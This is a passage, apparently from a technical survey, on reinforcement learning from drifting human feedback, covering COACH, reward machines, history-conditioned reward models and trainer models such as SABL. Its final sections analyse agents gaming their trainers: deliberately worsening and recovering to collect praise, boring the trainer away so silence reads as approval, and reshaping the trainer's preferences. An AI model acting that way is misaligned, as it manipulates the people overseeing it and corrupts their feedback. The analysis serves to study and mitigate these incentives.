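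For original COACH, the right trace length also depends on the kind of feedback. Reward feedback needs a long trace, because the benefit of an action may come later. With policy feedback, a short trace is safer, because a long one can make it worthwhile to prolong the episode. Exact advantage feedback works with either, though a long trace adds noise. A trainer who changes the kind of feedback halfway through can therefore make a good trace length a bad one without giving the program any sign of the change. Real-time COACH lets the trainer choose a trace for each rating, but only an expert is likely to know which to choose.

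### Later tests with people

Deep COACH, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, replaces the hand-built features with a neural network. Two of its authors trained agents in Minecraft to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 ratings. Original COACH, which could use only a simple linear policy, often failed to find the block. Sometimes it became "locked" into repeating one action regardless of feedback. The authors suspect that the mapping from complex images to a few actions caused this, but the shrinking factor 1 − p would have a similar effect. Deep COACH adds a strong bonus for keeping the action probabilities nearly equal, so a few ratings can change what the agent does.

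The trainers in this test were again experts, and the paper leaves non-experts to future work. The larger studies since then have mostly tested other methods. *CREW* (2024) recruited 50 people to train agents with a version of Deep TAMER, and *GUIDE* (2024) compared its own method with that version across 50 trainers. There seems to be no comparable study of COACH or E-COACH, even from 2025 or 2026.

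*From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) tests D-COACH, in which the teacher corrects the robot's actions, for example by indicating that it should have moved further left. The name can mislead, because the teacher doesn't rate the actions. Old corrections can push the policy the wrong way once it has changed, so D-COACH keeps only recent ones. This makes it overfit to the latest behaviour and learn less efficiently. A later version, BD-COACH, also learns to predict the teacher's correction from the state and the robot's action.

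## Reward models that take history as input

COACH handles a changing trainer by not using a value function. A program can instead keep the value function and give it the history missing from the state. This requires a *history-conditioned reward model*, which predicts the human reward from earlier states and actions as well as the current ones.

The formal setting is a *non-Markovian reward decision process* (NMRDP). It has the same states, actions and transition probabilities as an MDP, but the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) credits Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) with the first study of such rewards. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) reports that they attached each reward to a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events.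 For example, a formula might be true if the robot is in the office now and was in the mailroom earlier. The designer wrote these formulas, so the program didn't have to learn them.

A summary h can stand in for the whole history if it meets the same two conditions as the trainer state x:

h′ = δ(h, s, a) and r = R(s, a, h′)

The program can update h from its old value and the latest step, and h contains everything about the past that affects the reward. The Bellman equation for the augmented state is then

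V(s, h) = E[ R(s, a, h′) + γV(s′, h′) ]

Early and colleagues also require that the hidden history affect only the reward. A trainer who becomes irritated and gives lower scores meets this condition, but one who picks up the robot and moves it doesn't.

There are three common ways to build the summary. In each case, the model outputs a reward for the current step.

| Method | Input | What it remembers | Usual training signal | Typical failure |
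|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | The last k steps | Those k steps | Ratings of steps or clips | Misses older events |
| Reward machine | Named events, such as reaching the mailroom | The stage the task has reached | Rewards for sequences of events | Lacks a name for the event that matters |
| Recurrent network or transformer | States and actions | A learned summary | Scores or comparisons of clips | Learns a coincidence |

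### Fixed windows

A fixed window is enough for late key presses and for the trainer who rewards alternation, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which past events matter. It always meets the updating condition, because the program drops the oldest step and adds the newest.

The disadvantage is that the number of possible windows grows quickly with their length. In a grid with 30 squares and four actions that always work as intended, a robot can produce up to 30 × 4¹⁰, or about 31 million, different ten-step histories. A neural network can treat similar histories alike, but it still needs examples to learn which differences matter. A ten-step window can also lose relevant information. If a robot picks up the mail and then waits in the hall for 11 steps, the window no longer shows that it has the mail.

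### Reward machines

A reward machine, used earlier to solve the AB-or-BA problem, stores only the stage the task has reached. It consists of a finite set of machine states, a starting state, a rule for the next machine state and a rule for the reward. A separate labelling function turns what happens in the environment into named events, which are the machine's input.

*Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a two-state machine for delivering mail. In an invented version, a robot moves between a mailroom, a hall and an office, which stand in a row. It picks up the mail whenever it enters the mailroom. Delivering the mail to the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode.

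| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mail | Enters the mailroom | Has mail | 0 |
| No mail | Enters the office | No mail | 0 |
| Has mail | Enters the mailroom | Has mail | 0 |
| Has mail | Enters the office | Episode ends | 1 |

With γ = 0.9, the hall is worth 1 if the robot has the mail, because its next move can earn the reward. The mailroom is then worth 0.9, and the hall without the mail is worth 0.81. In the hall, the robot should therefore go to the office if it has the mail and to the mailroom if it doesn't. A value function that depended only on the robot's position couldn't represent this difference.

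Rens and Raskin show that any strategy has the same expected value in the original problem as in the MDP that combines the environment with the machine. Standard methods can therefore find the best strategy if the machine is correct.

To learn an unknown machine, they use L*, an algorithm that the computer scientist Dana Angluin invented for learning automata. L* tries selected sequences of events and records the rewards. In the mail task, "office" earns 0, but "mailroom, office" earns 0 and then 1. Because "office" has earned two different rewards, the machine needs at least two states. Once L* has a complete guess at the machine, it looks for a sequence where the guess predicts the wrong rewards.

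Ignoring a constant factor, the number of sequences it may have to try is

k² + kmn²

where k is the number of events, n is the number of machine states and m is the length of the longest counterexample. With two events, two states and counterexamples of length 3, this is 28. With ten events, ten states and counterexamples of length 20, it is about 20,000, which is far too many for a person to rate.

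The agent must also produce the exact sequence in each L* query, which is difficult when its actions have random effects. In *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020), the agent chooses actions that make the queried sequence as likely as possible, or that need the fewest steps on average to produce it. It then acts on the learned machine until a reward contradicts the machine, and resumes learning.

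Both versions assume that the task can restart at any time, with the reward machine back in its first state. This may not hold for a human trainer, who could still be irritated by the last attempt after the robot returns to the hall.

People may find it easier to compare sequences than to assign exact rewards. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) uses a method called REMAP to learn reward machines from preferences between sequences. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) infers the machine without ratings, from observations of an agent that already behaves optimally.

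These methods depend on useful event labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes the labels as knowledge the user can provide. A user might label the mailroom and the office but not think to label "bumped into a colleague", even if that is what annoys the trainer. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts from raw state trajectories instead.

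Rewards for intermediate steps can also show how far the agent has progressed. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026), an agent earns 1, 2 and 10 for completing three office errands in order, so each reward shows that it has reached a new stage. In the mail task, picking up the mail earns nothing, so the program can learn the importance of this step only from what happens later.

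### Learning a summary from whole trajectories

Early and colleagues train a neural network to summarize the history without using named events. Their training data gives only the total reward for each trajectory, so the network must learn to infer the reward for each step.

They treat this as *multiple-instance learning*, in which a label applies to a bag of items rather than to each item. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. The network predicts a reward for each step and is trained to reduce the squared difference between the sum of these predictions and the score.

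The memory comes from an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network. It carries a list of numbers from step to step and learns what to keep, change or erase. In these experiments, the list usually needs only two numbers. Early and colleagues compare four networks:

- The memoryless network predicts each reward from the current state and action and adds up the predictions.
- The embedding-space LSTM predicts the total from its memory at the end. To get the reward for a step, it predicts the total before and after that step and takes the difference.
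- The instance-space LSTM predicts a reward from its memory at every step and adds up these rewards during training.
- The skip-connection LSTM does the same, but also uses the current state and action directly to predict the reward, so its memory can concentrate on the past.

In addition to the Key, Charger and Timer tasks described earlier, they use two others. In Moving, the treasure slides from side to side. In a version of Lunar Lander, a standard spacecraft simulation, the craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad and then take off and hover. The table gives the mean squared error in the predicted total reward. Totals for Lunar Lander are divided by 100, so its errors aren't comparable with the others.

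| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 2.30 |
| Embedding-space LSTM | 3.2 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Instance-space LSTM | 7.3 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Skip-connection LSTM | 0.6 | 5.3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

Memory reduces the error in the predicted total reward on every task, but a model that predicts the total accurately can still get the reward at each step wrong. On Timer, the embedding-space LSTM's mean squared error for the reward at each step is about 102, compared with 0.22 for the memoryless network. The true rewards are only −1, 0 or 1, so the LSTM's typical error is about ten times the size of the largest reward. The skip-connection LSTM predicts the reward at each step most accurately on all five tasks, though it is only slightly better than the memoryless network on Lunar Lander.

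The Lunar Lander results also look better than an ordinary user could expect. Many of the networks got stuck during training, and the table includes only the five out of each ten that predicted rewards most accurately. With a human trainer, nobody could select networks this way, because the true reward for each step would be unknown. Selecting them by their error in predicting the total might be a reasonable substitute, since most of the excluded networks had also predicted totals poorly.

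Early and colleagues train agents on the LSTM's predicted rewards and include its memory in the agents' state. The memory resets at the start of each episode. Of the agents with learned rewards, those using the skip-connection LSTM perform closest to agents that receive the true rewards and the true hidden information. On Timer and Lunar Lander, they outperform those agents. Errors in the learned reward may have given them more guidance along the way, or the learned memory may have been easier to use than the true hidden information.

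Programmed rules supplied all the scores, so Early and colleagues imitated unreliable human raters by swapping scores between trajectories. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30 percent of the scores before the skip-connection LSTM did as badly as the memoryless network did with correct scores. But random swaps don't resemble a trainer who gradually becomes stricter, and people rarely give a score that equals an exact sum of rewards. The researchers acknowledge that human labels would also be scarcer and probably take a less informative form, such as comparisons.

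### Preference Transformer

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) used human labels. The researchers did the labelling themselves because, they said, they wanted reliable judgements from experts. For each label, a researcher watched two three-second clips of 100 steps each and chose the better one or called it a tie. Labelling took ten minutes or less for most tasks and never more than two hours.

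Preference Transformer replaces the usual sum of per-step rewards with a weighted sum. The reward for each step can depend on everything earlier in the clip, and its importance weight depends on the whole clip. The model predicts that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher weighted sum. In one maze clip, the weight rose sharply when a simulated ant turned towards its goal, and in another it rose when the ant fell on its back.

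Kim and colleagues trained agents on existing recordings, using different reward models. One was an LSTM, the skip-connection network from Early and colleagues, adapted to learn from preferences.

| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Memoryless model | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
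| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Preference Transformer had the best average of the three learned models in every group, but this isn't strong evidence that the human judgements depended on history. Kim and colleagues also trained the models on labels from a program that added up the benchmark's memoryless rewards. With these labels, Preference Transformer still averaged 50 in the mazes, compared with 26 for the memoryless model. Much of its advantage must therefore come from something other than history dependence in the human judgements. Kim and colleagues suggest that its use of history produces rewards that are easier to learn from.

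On the hopping and walking tasks, it had a large advantage with human labels but almost none with the program's labels. This looks more like an effect of human judgement, though most of the difference comes from a single dataset on which the memoryless model's results varied widely. The LSTM, which also has memory, did worse than the memoryless model on the robot arm.

People's choices may also look history-dependent if people judge each step by its advantage under the best policy, as in a model by Knox and colleagues described in the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That advantage depends only on the current state and action, so the model needs no memory, and according to the survey it may predict real choices better than summed rewards do.

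The importance weights cause a further problem because Preference Transformer learns from weighted totals, but the agent receives the rewards without the weights. Suppose one clip has rewards of 3 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has rewards of 2 and 2 with weights of 0.5 each. The model predicts that people will prefer the first clip, by 2.7 to 2, but an agent adding up the unweighted rewards will prefer the second, by 4 to 3. Giving the agent the weights wouldn't be straightforward, because they also depend on later steps in the clip, which haven't happened yet when the agent acts.

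A transformer has no running memory like an LSTM's. When Preference Transformer supplies rewards to an agent, it reads only the last 100 steps, which cover three seconds. It learns how to use the steps in this window, but the window's length is fixed, so anything that happened earlier doesn't affect the reward.

*PrefMoE* (2026) argues that even reward models that take history as input usually fit a single reward function to all the labels, as if they came from one consistent person, although large sets of labels often reflect conflicting standards. It combines several expert networks to represent these differences. When two people disagree, a single network with memory might instead fit the disagreement using some irrelevant difference in the clips' histories.

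*RLAF* (2025) learns history-dependent rewards from preferences that an automaton generates. It proves that the agent's policy will be nearly optimal if, among other things, the preferences are consistent, which an automaton can guarantee but a person can't.

### The agent needs the same memory

A designer can easily give the reward model a memory but forget to give one to the policy and the value function. The reward is then Markov with respect to the reward model's state but not the agent's.

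Suppose the mail robot's reward model is perfect, but its value table records only its position. During training, each episode starts in the hall, where the robot chooses its direction at random. Half of its moves from the hall to the office happen with the mail and earn 1, while the other half earn nothing. Q-learning then assigns a value of 0.84 to going to the office and 0.68 to going to the mailroom. After training, the robot goes back and forth between the hall and the office without ever fetching the mail, although every reward it learned from was correct.

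Without memory, the robot's best policy is to choose at random in the hall, which has a value of about 0.57. If the machine state is added to its own state, the robot can deliver the mail in three moves, for a value of 0.81.

The agent needs enough information to work out everything in the reward model's memory that affects future rewards, but it doesn't need an identical copy of that memory. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) cites a proof that the current state and the machine state together give enough information for a task that a reward machine describes. Early and colleagues meet the requirement by passing the LSTM's memory to the agent.

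The agents in Preference Transformer's main experiments had no such memory. They may have done well anyway because their state already contained most of what mattered. When Kim and colleagues gave the policy and value function some history in another experiment, Preference Transformer's average score fell from 49 to 38 in the mazes and from 84 to 77 in the hopping and walking tasks. They suspect the scores fell because the learning algorithm's settings suited memoryless agents.

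This experiment doesn't test the requirement properly, because the only history it included was the predicted reward for the previous step. In the mail task, that number would be 0 whether the robot had just come from the mailroom or the office. A better test would compare agents that received the reward model's full input with agents that received only the current state.

The best policy may also depend on history when people rate whole episodes, as *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) notes. In that paper, people give each episode one of several scores.

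Another approach lets the agent learn its own summary of the history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the summary and the policy together to maximize reward, and proves that its algorithm converges. In its experiments, this worked better than learning a summary by making predictions. This design gives the policy the memory it uses, but a program that also learns the reward from human feedback still has to learn which past events affect the ratings.

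Exploration bonuses may also need to depend on history. Many agents receive a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes a bonus that depends only on the current observation, even though the policy has a memory. With such a bonus, the mail robot would receive no more for entering a familiar hall with the mail for the first time than for entering it without the mail, so it would have no extra reason to explore what it could now do there.

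### What memory costs

Early and colleagues used 5,000 trajectories for each of the four simpler tasks. If a person took ten seconds to watch and score each trajectory, labelling a single task would take about 14 hours. Preference Transformer needed at most 1,000 comparisons per dataset, so learning with memory doesn't always require so many labels. But a larger memory gives the agent more to learn. In Charger, the charge has 51 possible levels, so a value table would need 51 entries for every position.

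Scores for whole trajectories also leave it unclear which step earned the reward. Suppose that in every recorded episode the mail robot either delivers the mail or never picks it up. A model that gives 1 for the pickup and 0 for the delivery will predict every total, but an agent trained on it will get no reward for going to the office.

Recording some episodes in which the robot picks up the mail but doesn't deliver it would expose the error. Early and colleagues did something similar for the Key task by limiting the number of episodes with each type of outcome, so that their data included episodes in which the agent found the key but not the treasure. A person training one robot probably won't produce data this balanced.

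*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that preferences between shorter segments make credit assignment easier. However, short segments may hide relevant history. If a rater sees only the last three seconds of a delivery, they may not know whether the robot went to the mailroom first.

A summary can also stop working when the agent's behaviour changes. Suppose the mail robot has always delivered the mail within five steps of picking it up. The network may have learned to summarise the history by whether the robot was in the mailroom during the last five steps, which fits the data as well as whether it has the mail. If a closed door later forces the robot to take a route longer than five steps, such a model will predict no reward for a correct delivery.

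Reward machines can have this problem too. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that several machines can encode the same reward function if they differ only on sequences that the environment doesn't allow. Two machines can also give the same rewards on every sequence the agent has tried but different rewards on one it tries later.

Retraining the reward model on new ratings may correct it, but can also change what the numbers in its memory mean. A number that used to be high when the robot had the mail might now be low. PEBBLE keeps its stored experience current by recalculating the rewards. A program whose reward model has a learned memory would also have to replay each stored episode from the beginning to recalculate the memory at every step. Even then, its value function would have been trained on the old numbers.

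### Why history doesn't remove drift

A model that resets its memory after each episode gives the same trajectory the same reward at minute five and minute fifty of training. If the trainer gets tired and scores that trajectory 1 the first time and 0.5 the second, the model will predict about 0.75. A longer clip doesn't help, because it still doesn't show the trainer's fatigue.

Keeping the memory running for the whole session would let the network track elapsed time, but it would have only one example of each minute to learn from. It might also use the agent's behaviour as a proxy for time. Suppose the mail robot wanders on its way to the office early in the session and walks straight there later, while the trainer gets tired and gives lower scores for everything. Wandering then coincides with higher scores, so the network may learn that the trainer likes wandering. A memoryless model could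 make a similar mistake, but a model with memory can fit many more patterns.

Adding the time as an input wouldn't show whether the trainer had become tired or disliked straight routes, because the robot's behaviour and the time changed together. The robot would have to wander again late in the session to distinguish the two explanations, unless a model of the trainer made this possible without the extra data.

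## Modelling the trainer

A reward model predicts the trainer's rating. A *trainer model* is also meant to explain the rating, by separating its causes into a stable aim g, which is what the trainer wants the agent to do, and the changing trainer state x. If praise for approaching the wall fades, the program can attribute the change to x and keep its estimate of g unchanged, so that the agent pursues the trainer's aim rather than praise.

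### Inferring the aim and the trainer state together

After feedback f on action a in state s, the program updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(g, x | f) ∝ P(f | s, a, g, x) × P(g, x)

The last factor is the estimated probability of each combination of aim and trainer state before the feedback. The factor before it, the trainer model, gives the probability that a trainer with that aim, in that state, would respond this way. The symbol ∝ means that the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Before the next rating, the program adjusts the probabilities of x because the trainer may have become tired or wandered off.

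In an invented example, the wall robot approaches the wall and the trainer does nothing. One kind of trainer shows approval by staying silent, and is silent after 86 percent of right actions and 14 percent of wrong ones. Another is inattentive, and is silent 90 percent of the time whatever the robot does. The robot starts with a 50 percent probability that approaching is right and a 50 percent probability that waiting is. Silence from the approving trainer raises the probability for approaching to 86 percent, while silence from the inattentive trainer leaves it unchanged.

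If the robot doesn't know which trainer it has, it must consider four combinations. Next it tries waiting, and the trainer punishes it. The approving trainer punishes 85.5 percent of wrong actions and 4.5 percent of right ones, while the inattentive trainer punishes 9.5 percent of wrong actions and 0.5 percent of right ones.

| Right action and kind of trainer | At the start | After the silence | After the punishment |
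|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching, approving | 25% | 30.7% | 88.4% |
| Waiting, approving | 25% | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Approaching, inattentive | 25% | 32.1% | 10.3% |
| Waiting, inattentive | 25% | 32.1% | 0.5% |

At first, the silence mainly suggests that the trainer isn't paying attention. The punishment then suggests that the trainer was watching, so the earlier silence now counts as approval. The probability that approaching is right is then 98.7 percent, compared with 95 percent from the punishment alone.

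### SABL

These percentages follow from the trainer model in SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), an algorithm from *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* by Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues. In this model, the trainer first judges whether the action was right, and gets it wrong with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ⁺ after judging it right and μ⁻ after judging it wrong. Therefore

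P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

The approving trainer has ε = 0.05, μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.1, while the inattentive trainer has μ⁺ = μ⁻ = 0.9. A dog trainer who gives treats but rarely scolds would have a low μ⁺ and a high μ⁻, so silence would suggest that the dog had made a mistake.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) report in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that trainers differ in whether they respond to right actions, wrong actions or both. In 227 training sessions with volunteers, trainers mostly rewarded right actions and ignored wrong ones in 125, and usually responded to both in 93. They mostly punished in six and rarely responded at all in three. But the researchers had deliberately recruited dog trainers. When Mechanical Turk workers trained the same virtual dog, they usually responded to both right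 and wrong actions in 151 of 178 sessions, which leaves the learner less silence to interpret.

SABL needs to know μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL, infers them from situations where explicit feedback has already revealed the right action. It then scores each action by

α × (praises − punishments) + β × silences

where α is positive. The program makes β positive if silence seems to mean approval and negative if it seems to mean disapproval.

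In the user studies, a rat appeared at one of 12 places around a field, and people taught the dog which of four directions to run in. In the first study, the dog learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, 17 percent with a learner resembling TAMER, and 19 percent with one that recorded silence as zero, as Cobot did. This result does not measure the value of interpreting silence, because SABL treated μ⁺ and μ⁻ as equal here and therefore ignored silence. Some of SABL's advantage may come from counting only the last key press after each action, which let trainers correct a slip.

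The second study is a better test because it compared this version of SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned the whole task in 23 percent of sessions with SABL and 50 percent with I-SABL. But only 26 people finished training at least one dog, and most sessions came from trainers who rewarded a lot and punished little. Silence from these trainers is unusually informative.

A simulation shows what happens if the learner misinterprets silence. A program played the trainer in a grid world, and the learner had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer was teaching. The table gives the average number of steps this took.

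| What the learner does with silence | Trainer mostly rewards | Trainer mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 153 | 191 |
| Interprets it correctly | 65 | 51 |
| Interprets it the wrong way round | Usually failed | Usually failed |
| Infers what it means (I-SABL) | 69 | 76 |

Both algorithms learn one right action for each situation. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues describe a version that instead infers a goal, such as moving a blue chair to the purple room. The agent can then plan its route through places where it has never received feedback. Thirty Mechanical Turk workers each taught six such tasks to virtual dogs, which learned 90 percent of the tasks.

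Another variant, Advantage-SABL, appears in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks* (2019). It makes the chances of praise, punishment and silence depend on the action's advantage, not just on whether the action was right.

### When silence changes its meaning

SABL assumes that the trainer's state stays fixed during a session. This was roughly true of the volunteers. In the first study, 85 percent of sessions showed the same strategy in both halves. In another 7 percent, the trainer mostly rewarded at first and later punished mistakes as well. One participant told Loftin and colleagues about switching to random rewards once the dog improved. After such a switch, silence no longer signals a mistake and is almost neutral.

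A trainer might also switch halfway from mostly rewarding to mostly punishing. Over the whole session, silence would be about equally common after right and wrong actions. I-SABL could infer that silence is uninformative, although it was informative in both halves.

Assuming that the trainer is always present is riskier still. With the approving trainer from the earlier example, each silence multiplies the odds that an action is right by 0.86/0.14, or about 6.1. If the robot repeats an action five times without a response, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to about 8,700 to 1, even if the trainer has left the room.

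If the model also includes a 10 percent chance, before each step, that the trainer leaves for good, the odds never rise above about 6 to 1, however long the silence lasts. After the second unanswered action, further silence is mostly evidence that the trainer has left.

### Policy shaping

Policy shaping uses a simpler trainer model, with one number, C, for the probability that a piece of feedback is correct. (MacGlashan and colleagues point out that it has nothing to do with the trainers' strategy of the same name.) If Δ is the number of times the trainer has praised an action minus the number of times they have punished it, the probability that the action is good is

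C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.7, one instance of praise gives a probability of 70 percent, and three give 93 percent. The program multiplies this probability by the probability that ordinary Q-learning, using the task's own reward, would choose the action, and then rescales the results.

Fading praise does no harm here, because silence leaves the count unchanged. The dog that was praised once for the detour and later several times for the short route will keep preferring the short route after the praise stops. The program has more trouble when the trainer changes their mind. If the trainer praises an action ten times and then punishes it five times, Δ is still 5 and the program still assigns a 98.6 percent probability to the action being good.

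Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tested policy shaping with 26 people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*. Participants watched recorded games of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On average they were silent 30 percent of the time. They first rated the videos without instructions about silence, then rated mirror images of the same videos after being told how Pac-Man would interpret it. Half were told that silence would mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that silence would mean it could have done better. A new agent then learned two game boards with each set of feedback, and the table shows its average score over 1,000 games.

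| Source of feedback | First board | Second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one winning strategy | 444 | 372 |
| People without instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "could be better" | 459 | 410 |

People did better than the program because they also approved of good moves outside its winning strategy. The instructions mattered too, but everyone rated the videos with the new instructions second, so practice or boredom may have affected those scores.

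The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as "good" improved learning, even with feedback from people who had been told that silence meant "could be better". People may naturally use silence to approve, but Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may instead have come from the quality of the recorded moves. Those moves were better than random ones, so the agent learned better when the researchers marked *every* move as good than when they marked every one as bad. The recorded player didn't learn from the feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the meaning of silence changes as an agent improves.

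### Trainers who are still learning

The trainer may also still be learning what they like or how the task works. Giles and Chan (2020) study this in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, giving the example of someone who doesn't know how much they enjoy a kind of music until they have heard it. A person ranking examples may also misunderstand the instructions at first.

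One program infers a person's reward function from the person's actions, not from ratings. The reward function is fixed, but the person's value estimates change with experience. The program simulates a learner for each candidate reward function. After each of the person's actions, it calculates how likely each simulated learner was to act the same way, updates the probabilities of the candidates, and then trains each simulated learner on the outcome.

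A learner's choices can reveal more about their preferences than an expert's. In one example, two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so their presses reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples.

In a larger test, the researchers adjusted four reward functions so that an expert would behave identically under all of them. The program therefore could not identify the right one by watching the expert, but it eventually did so by watching a learner, provided the learner was sufficiently consistent.

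Inferring a reward function from demonstrations can fail if a program treats a learner as an expert. One test used a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, each with a starting probability of 4 percent. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, a program that assumed fixed behaviour assigned the true reward function a probability barely above 4 percent. A program that assumed the demonstrator was learning did just as badly when the demonstrator's behaviour was fixed.

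Getting the details of the learning wrong did much less harm. The simulated learners had a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that controlled how much they learned from later rewards instead of their own estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, the program gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 percent for every assumed setting from 0 to 0.8. However, all the demonstrators were programs with known learning rules, and a person may not learn like any of them.

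### Is the trainer state too vague to specify?

Knox and colleagues considered treating the trainer as a hidden part of the environment in a partially observable MDP. They rejected the idea because a hidden state that could predict whether the trainer gives feedback, and how late it arrives, would probably have to describe the trainer's attention and thought processes, which they thought were too vague to specify accurately.

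But a trainer model may not need to be accurate. I-SABL reduces the trainer's use of silence to two numbers, and it still helped people train the dog. Zhang and colleagues mention work that accounts for trainers who may not be paying attention, and attention could be a single yes-or-no variable. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates, during learning, how consistent each trainer is. In its experiments, the agent learned almost as fast as one that knew the true consistency. The method also coped with adversarial trainers; a program can learn from reliably wrong feedback by reversing it.

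These results don't fully answer the objection. The simulated trainers in SABL's tests followed the same formula that the learner used, so the learner only had to find the right parameter values. Giles and Chan's results also show that an approximate model can be good enough if it has the right general form, but almost useless otherwise. A cautious design should therefore include a trainer state in which feedback means nothing, like the inattentive trainer in the first example, so that the program can ignore signals that the other states can't explain.

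### A higher standard or a different aim?

Even a program with the right form of trainer model may be unable to tell a change in x from a change in g. In this invented example, a rating is the value the trainer places on an action minus the trainer's standard. The trainer values approaching at 2, dancing at 1.5 and waiting at 0, and the standard is 1. By minute fifty, the rating for approaching has fallen from 1 to 0, either because the standard has risen to 2 or because the trainer has lost interest in the wall and values approaching at only 1.

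| Action | Rating at minute five | Minute fifty, higher standard | Minute fifty, different aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dancing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Waiting | −1 | −2 | −1 |

A robot that always approaches gets ratings only from the first row, so both explanations fit its log perfectly. But it should keep approaching if the trainer's standard has risen and start dancing if the trainer's aim has changed. One new rating of dancing would show which explanation is right, as long as the model has the right form, whereas more ratings of approaching would not.

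If the trainer expects more only of actions the robot has mastered, the standard for approaching could rise while the others stay the same. All three ratings would then match the last column even though the aim hadn't changed. The program would need other evidence, such as the trainer's answer when asked whether they would rather see the robot approach or dance.

SABL can't represent a rising standard because it treats each action as either right or wrong. If the trainer praises the dog's detour early on and punishes it later, the two responses cancel out exactly. Knox and colleagues noticed that trainers usually accept any of several policies that are good enough. They suggest that this set of policies may shrink if the agent does better than expected and grow if the trainer gets bored. A model with such a set could treat the detour as acceptable at first and unacceptable later, while still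 ranking it above walking through the green squares.

Another way to separate the trainer from the aim is to observe the trainer when the program already knows the aim. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) does this to estimate how reliably a person's feedback follows a reward function. Each person answers five queries for each of four known reward functions, and then five about the one the program has to learn. To track a changing trainer, the program would have to repeat the calibration during the session. Asking 20 calibration queries for every five useful ones would soon tire the trainer, adding to one of the effects the calibration is meant to measure.

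### When it pays to get worse

An agent that can predict the trainer state can also exploit it. Trainers often praise improvement. Suppose one trainer's reward depends only on the change in the agent's performance, which is measured from 0 to 1. The trainer multiplies each gain by w and subtracts each loss in full, so w > 1 is a form of positivity bias. The trainer state is the agent's last performance.

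An agent already performing at 1 earns nothing by staying there. If it drops to 0 it loses 1, and if it recovers on the next step it gains w, discounted by γ. Repeating this forever is worth

(γw − 1) / (1 − γ²)

The cycle therefore pays if w is greater than 1/γ.

| Discount factor | Value of the cycle with w = 1 | Value with w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −0.53 | 1.84 |
| 0.99 | −0.50 | 24.4 |

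Staying good is always worth 0, so with w = 1.5 both far-sighted agents relapse and recover forever. The myopic agent stays good because it counts only the immediate loss from relapsing. The reward model predicts every rating correctly, so it isn't the cause. Better predictions make the problem worse, because the agent can plan the cycle instead of discovering it by accident.

A real trainer would probably notice the pattern after a few relapses and stop praising the recoveries. The trainer could also compare each performance with the best so far and praise only a new record. The more general solution is to use the trainer model to infer the trainer's aim and have the agent maximise that. If good performance is worth 1 per step to the trainer and γ is 0.9, staying good is worth 10, while the cycle of relapse and recovery is worth only 4.74.

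A trainer model doesn't remove such incentives if the agent still maximises signs of approval. For instance, an agent that counts silence as approval could do well by boring the trainer until they leave.

### Changing the trainer

An agent can exploit the trainer's habits, but it can also change the trainer into someone who is easier to please, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues define a system as having an *incentive* for such influence if every optimal policy makes the person's cognitive state develop differently from how it would if the system did nothing.

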